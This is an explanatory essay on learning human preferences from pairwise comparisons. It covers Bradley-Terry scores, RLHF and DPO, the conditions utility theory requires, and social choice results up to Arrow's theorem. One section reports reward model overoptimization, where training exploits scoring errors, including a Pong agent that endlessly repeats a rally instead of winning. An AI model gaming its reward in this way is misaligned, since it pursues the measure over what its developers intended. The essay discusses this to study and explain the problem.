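# Learning human preferences from comparisons: the assumptions and where they fail

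## How preferences are learned from comparisons, and what this assumes

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which doesn't necessarily make its answers helpful. Nobody has a rule for helpfulness that a computer could check, but people can often recognize it, and they usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Preference learning turns many such picks into a numerical score and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

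The statistical methods behind RLHF are much older than RLHF itself. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model of how people judge which of two stimuli is greater. It assumes that the same stimulus makes a slightly different impression each time. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most RLHF still uses to turn paired comparisons into scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined that formula with modern reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour.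 They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general text requests, and its three steps became the standard recipe. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, which are users' questions or instructions, and trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model instead of people to score each answer. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those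 of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

A single comparison carries very little information. In *Lecture 2* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer attributes the color to air molecules scattering short wavelengths, the other only to physics in general, and the rater picks the first. The reward model, usually a language model with a last layer that outputs one number, has to assign scores that make thousands of such choices likely.

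For this it needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second 73% of the time, and the second beats the third 73% of the time, because one point separates each pair. Two points separate the first from the third, so the first wins 88% of the time. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same percentages. Note that the 88% is a prediction and could turn out false: once the two 73% figures are in, the model leaves no freedom about the remaining pair. (Economists derive the same formula from a random utility model, in which the chooser adds noise to each score and takes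 the higher total.)

Nobody observes the scores, so training runs the formula backwards. For every recorded comparison the procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. If the chosen answer already scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picked the answer that scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the push on the score gap is nearly three times as strong. Over a hundred choices between the same two answers, a 73 to 27 split is best fitted by a gap of one point.

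Some of the details are judgement calls. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the score gap. Raters often also indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting. Meta included strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

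### From scores to a trained model

In the last step the training procedure raises the average score of the model's answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximize: average score − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one produced by the imitation step. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. On paper, the exact solution is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives each of the earlier answers, with scores 2, 1 and 0, a third of the time. With β at 1, the trained model gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β at 0.5, it gives the first 87% of the time.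 Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with no penalty, the best model gives the top-scoring answer every time, however many raters preferred another.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO works backward from the exact solution. If the best model multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β), then an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for that answer and the reference model's, plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the language model's own probabilities, which ordinary training can reduce without trial and error. The assumption about people does not change. Raheja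 and Pochhi point out that DPO avoids the errors a reward model makes on unfamiliar answers, but still converts choices between pairs into one score per answer.

### What the score takes for granted

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula gives each answer a single score. Because the ordering of numbers is transitive, it assumes that preferences are too, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, list transitivity and completeness (the rater can rank any two answers) as conditions that choice models require before a score can represent a preference. The formula's other assumptions concern where the choices come from.

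*Stability* is the assumption that a rater has a preference before being asked and would give the same answer, up to random error, if asked again. A stable rater can still change answers often. If a rater picks A with a 73% chance, independently each time, two answers will agree only about 61% of the time. But stability requires that these changes follow no pattern. If a rater picks A 73% of the time in the first hour of work and 50% in the third, no single score gap in the reward model can match both rates. Lambert raises this worry about labelling in sequence in *The Nature of Preferences*, since training treats the judgements as independent while the person's preferences may shift between them. Agreement on a second asking is also weaker evidence for stability than it looks, because the rater may remember the first answer, or may have had no preference beforehand and improvised the same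 answer twice.

*Context-independence* is the assumption that a choice between two options does not depend on wording, order, or which other options are present. If it holds, swapping the answers on the screen does not change how often each one wins, and adding a third answer does not change the odds between the first two (choice theorists call this last condition Luce's independence). Suppose that A wins 73% of the time when it is shown first and 55% when it is shown second, and that half of the raters see each order. The pooled figure is 64%, and the reward model will learn a gap of about 0.6 points, which is not accurate for either order. Shuffling the order stops the effect from favouring one answer, but it does not correct for an answer that looks thorough only because its rival is short.

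*Aggregability* is the assumption that different people's preferences can be combined into one score. This is easy when people differ only by noise, because splitting the raters by age, country or anything else would then give the same percentages in every group. But if 73 of 100 raters always pick A and 27 always pick B, the pooled data are identical to those from 100 people who each pick A 73% of the time. The fitted gap between A and B is one point in both cases, but in the divided population it reflects only how many people prefer A, not how strongly anyone prefers either option. Telling the two populations apart would require asking the same people repeatedly or recording who gave which answer.

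A combined score can still be useful when people disagree, but some rule has to settle how much each person's choices count. One candidate is the Borda count, which ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win. Fitting a single reward model to pooled choices applies a rule without anyone having picked it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. They found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This is mild evidence that the result extends to similar contractors, and they called for more work on wider groups and on questions where people disagree.

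Raheja and Pochhi write that real preferences violate both transitivity and the assumption that preferences depend only on differences in score. Experiments with raters are needed to measure how often this happens and by how much. Scores only approximate preferences, so small violations would be tolerable for many uses.

### Why errors grow when a model is trained against the score

Training favors answers with high scores, including those whose scores are high by mistake. Suppose a prompt has a thousand possible answers, all equally likely at the start and all deserving a score of 0, but the reward model wrongly gives one of them a 10. The reward model is still very accurate on average, with an error of only 0.01. Yet under the exact solution given earlier, with β at 1, the trained model gives the overrated answer about 96% of the time. With β at 5, it does so less than 1% of the time. Limiting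 this effect is a large part of why the penalty exists.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong using a reward model built from comparisons collected at the start, with no new ones added during training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured this kind of failure in language models and treated it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. True quality first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell past some point while the reward model's score kept rising.

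Where that point lies depends on how many comparisons the reward model has seen. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a bound under which the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past the point where the two are equal, further training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If the gain follows only the square root of the logarithm, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 adds about 3%. They tested this scaling law on 1,000 prompts with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation.

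But a reward model with 70 billion parameters made those comparisons in place of people, and smaller reward models were trained to recover its scores from its choices. One fixed score therefore generated every label, which makes stability, context-independence and aggregability true by construction. The law describes errors from having too little data, which shrink slowly as the data grow. More data seems unlikely to fix an error that comes from a false assumption. If raters favour whichever option comes first, or if pooling hides a minority's preferences, more comparisons of the same kind will only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

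### What human comparisons are used for now

Developers now also train models with signals other than human choices. In mathematics and programming, they can reward a model for reaching a known solution or writing code that runs correctly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such checkable rewards as cheaper and less subjective. The survey also covers AI raters that replace human ones, sometimes guided by written principles. A newer option is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

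Comparisons are still used where no answer is simply correct, as in Lambert's example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference judgements and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision for such tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models fitted to preferences apply most widely but are opaque. Comparisons are also used to evaluate models, and this has become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that ranks models by asking users to choose between two answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

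Some methods that appear to replace comparisons are themselves trained with them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the choice recorded in a set of paired comparisons. If the people who made those choices were swayed by the order of the answers, this training rewards the judge for being swayed too.

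## When one person's choices can be summed up in a score

Disagreement between raters makes it hard to give each answer a score, but even one person's choices among a few answers must meet certain conditions before scores can describe them. Economists and psychologists worked out these conditions during the twentieth century. Roughly, the stricter the conditions a person's choices meet, the more the scores mean, and RLHF uses its scores in ways that require strict conditions.

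### Scores that carry only an order

Suppose a rater can rank any two answers to a prompt, with ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive. If the number of answers is finite, some score always matches her ranking. One such score counts, for each answer, how many answers it is at least as good as, including itself. If there are three answers and she prefers A to B and B to C, then A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 100, 2 and 1, would describe her ranking just as well. Economists call such a score *ordinal utility*.

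*Cardinal utility* is a score whose differences can also be compared, as with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but if the temperature rose twice as much in the morning as in the afternoon on one scale, it did on the other too.

The distinction matters because RLHF raises an average score, and averages depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose one model always gives answer B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. The following three sets of scores all rank A above B and B above C. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, both models average 2. If they score 100, 2 and 1, the second model averages 50.5 and the first averages 2. If they score 3, 2.9 and 1, the second model averages 2 and the first averages 2.9.

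### Reading a ranking off choices

Because nobody can observe a ranking directly, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to start from what people buy. He required that someone who buys A when B is also affordable never buys B when A is affordable. Hendrik Houthakker extended this to chains in 1950. If a person's purchases rank A above B and B above C, no purchase may rank C above A, and the same rule applies to longer chains. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite list of purchases and prices contains no such cycles (in a version of the condition that allows for ties), one can always calculate utility numbers that the purchases maximize.

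We can test whether a ranking fits one person's choices between pairs of answers by drawing an arrow from each chosen answer to the rejected one. If no path of arrows leads back to its start, some ranking fits every choice.

Passing this test is weak evidence when there are few answers. Someone who flips a coin for each pair will avoid a cycle 75% of the time with three answers (three pairs), but only 12% of the time with five answers (ten pairs). Failing it is also hard to interpret. A cycle might mean that the rater's preferences changed between questions, which would violate stability, or that each pairing drew attention to a different feature, which would violate context-independence. It might also come from a single mistake, which the theory does not allow for.

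### What gambles add

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to make differences between scores meaningful, using choices between gambles. Suppose A is a detailed correct answer, B a short correct one and C a wrong one, with A scored 1 and C scored 0. B's score is the chance of A at which the rater finds a gamble between A and C exactly as good as getting B for certain. If the rater needs a 90% chance of A, with a 10% chance of C, then B scores 0.9. A rater who minds errors less might need only a 60% chance of A, so B would score 0.6. Both raters rank the answers the same way, but they should want different models. A model that gives A 80% of the time and C otherwise averages 0.8, so the first rater should prefer a model that always gives B, while the second should prefer the model that mixes A and C.

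This works if the rater's preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two more axioms. *Continuity* requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The resulting score is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The psychologist Duncan Luce pointed out that such systems of axioms combine principles of rationality with the assumption of a rich supply of gambles, so the rater must have preferences about a 90% chance and also about an 89.9% one.

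A language model is a kind of gamble, since it gives each possible answer with some probability. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this to justify the objective of RLHF. If someone's preferences over whole models satisfy the four axioms, then answers can be scored so that ranking models by their expected score, summed over prompts, matches that person's ranking. However, the standard comparison is between two definite answers rather than gambles, so it doesn't reveal this score.

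### From scores to chances

Real people's choices also vary from one occasion to the next. *Probabilising the consumer* recounts economists' attempts to model this from the 1930s onward. Two approaches from those decades lead to the formula that RLHF uses.

One such condition is an axiom that Luce published in 1959. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state it as a rule about a long menu and any shorter menu drawn from it that includes option A. The chance of picking A from the long menu must equal the chance of picking any of the shorter menu's options from the long menu, multiplied by the chance of picking A from the shorter menu alone. If every option has some chance of being picked, this rule holds exactly when each option has a positive weight and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. The logarithm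 of the weight is the score, and with two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. The ratio of two options' chances equals the ratio of their weights, so it stays the same whatever else is on the menu, which is Luce's independence.

The other approach is the random utility model. Thurstone added normally distributed noise to each option's score and assumed that the person chooses the option with the higher total. In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied the general case, where the noise can have any distribution and can be correlated across options. They derived conditions that the resulting choices must meet, for instance that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Luce's rule is the special case where each option gets independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Daniel McFadden used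 this case in the 1970s to forecast how people would travel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, presents reward models as random utility models with Gumbel noise.

### How much more Bradley-Terry demands than transitivity

Suppose a rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A against B and 2.33 to 1 for B against C, so A must beat C at 3.5 to 1, which is 77.8% of the time. Other conditions leave much more room:

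| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Random utility with any noise | at least 30% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Thurstone's model, equal and independent noise | 78.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.8% |

The 30% is the smallest possible overlap between two sets of draws. If A ranks above B in 60% of draws and B ranks above C in 70%, both are true in at least 30%, and A ranks above C in those draws. *Weak stochastic transitivity* only requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that, in the same case, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent.

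Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model nearly agree on close calls, so the exact shape of the noise seems to matter little there. It matters more when one option almost always wins. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, C beats A about once in 9,800 choices under Bradley-Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone's model.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe an equivalent condition for pairs, the product rule, which is easier to picture. If the rater answers each of the three pairs once, independently, her answers will sometimes form a cycle. With the percentages above, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A 9.3% of the time, and the reverse cycle is just as likely. The Bradley-Terry model allows cycles, but only if both directions are equally likely.

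Strong stochastic transitivity is a useful test because it applies to a whole family of models, those in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores and rises with that gap. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, because the gap from A to C includes the gap from A to B. This holds whatever curve connects gaps to chances, so if raters violate the condition, replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with another one will not help.

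### Red bus, blue bus

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's rule goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. *Debreu’s choice model* gives the version that became famous, in which a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. Then a red bus appears that is identical except for its color.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | not offered |
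| After, under Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, sensibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one after the second bus is added. The commuter doesn't care about color, so the odds between the two buses are also one to one, and each option gets a third of the choices. With buses in nine colors, the car's share would fall to 10%. The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. Each new bus gets its own random draw, and so another chance to have the highest score, whereas a commuter who feels like driving today will turn down every bus. Random utility models in general can handle this by correlating the noise on the two buses.

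The same thing can happen with answers. If 70% of choices favor an informative answer and 30% a concise one, Luce's rule puts the informative answer 0.85 points ahead when there is one of each. With three informative answers and one concise one, the informative answers get about 23% each. The concise answer is then chosen more often than any one of them, and Luce's rule puts it 0.25 points ahead. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, found this reversal with answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be informative. When each question came with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher even if a large majority preferred GPT-4's.

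They consider the flaw much less serious for ordinary pairs, and Luce's axiom has no content when every menu has two options, but Debreu's objection still applies to pairs. Suppose a rater is split evenly between answers A and B, which take very different approaches, and then a spelling mistake in B is corrected. She picks the corrected B over the original 99% of the time, but the spelling hardly affects her choice between the two approaches, so the corrected B beats A only 52% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 99%. If training sees all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that the corrected B beats the original 82% of the time instead of 99%, that the corrected B beats A 69% of the time instead of 52%, and that A beats the original B 67% of the time instead of 50%.

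### What the size of a gap measures

A reward model learns less from a rater who always makes the same choice between two options than from one who sometimes switches. If she picks A over B every time, any score for A that is higher than B's fits her choices, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information (which option is better), while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal cardinal information (by how much), given unlimited data. They stress that the cardinal result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and would fail for many other forms.

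Even if the Bradley-Terry model has the right form, the difference between two answers' scores measures how reliably a rater tells them apart, which may not match how much she cares about the difference. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice by accurate advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. But few people would accept a gamble that corrected the spelling at a 10% risk of the dangerous advice. None of the theorems above guarantees that the score that predicts choices is the same as the score that ranks gambles.

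### The defence that only order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that for many purposes none of this needs to hold. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Applying any increasing function to all the scores doesn't change which answer is highest. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes this in terms of ranks, since the procedure uses an answer's score only to determine what share of answers score lower. A reward model therefore has to score A above C, a property that Sun and colleagues call *order consistency*, but it doesn't have to predict that A beats C 77.8% of the time.

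This lets them use simpler methods. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer had won its comparison, without showing them the rival answer, and used the prediction as a score. They ran more than 12,000 experiments, selecting the best of 500 answers each time. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry reward models, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

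I find the central point hard to dispute for best-of-N.

The defence holds even in the spelling example, where the fitted scores get all three percentages wrong but still rank the corrected answer first. However, Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has a true score and that raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between true scores grows. These assumptions don't require the Bradley-Terry curve, but they still imply strong stochastic transitivity. Their guarantee also applies only when the reward model agrees with more than 85% of the raters' choices. In their experiments, between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong, and at 38% no model could be expected to agree with more than 62% of the choices. The experiments also used reward models in place of human raters, so a true order existed by construction.

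### Where order is not enough

RLHF usually trains a model with a penalty for distance from the starting model, rather than with best-of-N, and the result depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with β at 1, three equally likely answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 ended up at 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top score to 10 leaves the order unchanged but lifts the top answer's share above 99.9%. Best-of-2 gives 56%, 33% and 11% in both cases. Adjusting β can undo a change of unit, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, but it cannot undo a stretch that affects only the top of the scale.

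Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much this can matter. Suppose one answer beats a decent reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person might see little difference between them. But their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3 points, so training with β at 1 multiplies the probability of the slightly better answer relative to the other by 10. Wang and colleagues replace each score with the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference, which keeps the order the same but reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01. They derive this transformation from the goal of favoring answers in proportion to their chance of beating the reference. A different goal would require a different transformation, and the order of the answers doesn't determine which goal is right.

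Averaging over prompts creates a separate problem. Best-of-N can choose the best answer to each prompt without affecting any other prompt, but a trained model uses the same weights for all of them, so improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started, even though the overall loss fell.

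Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only the order of answers can always make such trade-offs correctly. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only those comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, while the other makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each, so counting wins favors the second model by two to one.

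Bradley-Terry uses choice frequencies to fill in the missing preference strengths, but most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which gives no frequency. Even when frequencies are available, they can mislead, as the spelling and medical examples show. Prompts also differ in how hard their answers are to judge. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares putting all prompts on one scale to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

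Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. In a small test, they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the payments favored the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. This suggests that raters can give useful information about how strong their preferences are. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the proof that the method finds the best model assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

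### Whether people meet the conditions

Each of these results shows that a score with certain properties exists if choices satisfy certain axioms. Neither mathematics nor the usual training data can establish that people satisfy them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that Luce's rule has testable consequences only where menus overlap to form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling each answer typically appears in just one comparison. Such data contain no cycles, so some set of scores will always fit them. A reward model may still fit badly because it has to score all answers with one network, but then the cause could be the network as easily as the raters.

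Having raters rank several answers at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, doesn't show whether their preferences are transitive. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the comparisons taken from it are always transitive, even if the rater's preferences are not.

A proper test of the Bradley-Terry formula requires the same person to judge all three pairs among three answers many times. Suppose her true rates are 60% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 70% for A over C. Given the first two rates, the formula predicts 77.8% for the third. After a hundred choices per pair, the discrepancy would be only about as large as its standard error. Being confident that the formula was wrong would take closer to a thousand choices per pair, and by then she would probably remember her earlier choices.

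## How welfare economics and social choice combine preferences

Even if every rater's preferences, including those over gambles, met the conditions for a score, adding the scores across raters would still require knowing how one person's points compare with another's. Economists argued about such comparisons for much of the twentieth century, and the argument helped shape social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

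### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Economists in the utilitarian tradition used to add up satisfaction across people. They reasoned that an extra pound brings more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises the total. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that nobody can test this. Economists can find out whether Ann prefers tea to coffee by asking her or watching what she picks. But asking can't settle whether Ann gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, because neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined someone who insisted that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. We could call this view hateful, but we couldn't refute it, nor could we prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. Robbins was happy to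 assume equality for purposes such as taxation, but he regarded it as a convention, not a scientific finding.

*The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes two groups of economists who disagreed with this view. One group thought such comparisons were value judgements but based policy on them anyway, and the other considered them part of science.

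The scores that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles don't settle the matter, because each person's scores have their own unit. Suppose Ann and Ben score two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, multiplied by ten | 0 | 10 |
| New total | 3 | 11 |

Multiplying Ben's scores by ten leaves all his preferences unchanged, including those over gambles, but it changes the winner from A to B. No choice Ben could make would show which of his two rows is right.

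Fitting separate Bradley-Terry scores to each rater would set the units by how consistently the rater chooses, which is the wrong basis for adding scores across raters. If one rater picks A over B 99% of the time, A scores 4.6 points higher than B for that rater. If two other raters each pick B 90% of the time, B scores 2.2 points higher for each of them. A wins the sum by 4.6 to 4.4, though the first rater may be more careful rather than have a stronger preference.

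Another method rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Suppose two raters prefer A and one prefers B, so that A wins by 2 to 1. Now add a third answer, C, which the first two raters consider terrible. They now give A 1, B 0.9 and C 0, while the third rater gives B 1, C 0.5 and A 0. B wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and all three raters prefer B to C. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, report that Kenneth Arrow called this method "extremely unsatisfactory" for reasons like this. They prove that six axioms lead to a different scale, which ignores an option if some other option or mixture of options is better for someone and worse for nobody. This scale ignores C, so A wins again. But it also counts each small preference for A as much as the third rater's large preference for B,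 which is a value judgement of the kind Robbins described.

### The retreat to unanimity

Many economists responded by using the *Pareto criterion*, which counts a change as an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. This requires no comparisons between people, but it leaves most choices undecided. If each of 50 raters independently has a 90% chance of preferring A to B, all 50 will prefer A only 0.5% of the time. If each of a thousand answers is somebody's single favorite, the criterion cannot rule out any of them.

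In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that can judge more changes. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a rich user would pay $100 to get a technical answer instead of a simple one, and nine poorer users would each pay $5 for the reverse. The technical answer passes because $100 exceeds $45. The test reintroduces comparisons between people because it in effect treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, endorses Anthony Atkinson's description of such devices as "avoidance strategies".

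### Condorcet's cycle

Majority voting also avoids comparing strengths of preference. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found a problem with it. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are transitive, but the majority's are not, so the result of a series of votes depends on their order. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins.

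A reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons would give all three options the same score, so it would predict an even split on every pair instead of two to one. If three voters rank the options at random, a cycle appears in 1 in 18 cases.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had studied one voting method. In 1951 Arrow asked whether any method could avoid the problem. A method here means a rule that takes everyone's ranking of the same options and returns a ranking for the group. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states in their modern form:

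- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others want.
- *Arrow's independence*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

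Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the least obvious condition. It rules out the *Borda count*, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. In Condorcet's example each option gets three points, so A and C tie. Suppose the voters' rankings change to BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter still ranks A and C in the same order, but the change in B's position has broken their tie, and C now has three points while A has two.

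Arrow's condition is easy to confuse with Luce's independence, which concerns how one person's odds of choosing one option over another respond to a change in the menu. In Arrow's condition, the menu stays fixed and people's rankings change. Arrow himself may have mixed up two conditions, since he illustrated his with a candidate who dies after the vote, which removes an option but doesn't change anyone's preferences.

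### Why the conditions conflict

One standard proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions makes one voter a dictator. A coalition *prevails* on A over B if the rule ranks A above B whenever every member prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Weak Pareto implies that the coalition of all voters prevails on every pair.

A coalition that prevails on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose it prevails on A over B. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The rule must rank A above B because the coalition prevails on that pair, and B above C because everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. The people outside the coalition could hold any view on A against C, and by independence, how people rank B cannot affect how the rule ranks A against C. So whenever the members all prefer A to C, the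 rule ranks A above C, whatever anyone else prefers. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

Any coalition of two or more people that prevails also contains a smaller coalition that prevails. Suppose we split the coalition into two parts and use Condorcet's rankings, so that the first part ranks the options ABC, the second ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them CAB. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If the rule also ranks A above C, then by independence the first part prevails on that pair, because only its members prefer A to C. Otherwise C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must also be above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part prevails.

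Repeating this step shrinks the coalition to one person, who gets their way on every pair and is therefore a dictator. The proof needs unrestricted domain to guarantee that the rule can handle the rankings used in the proof.

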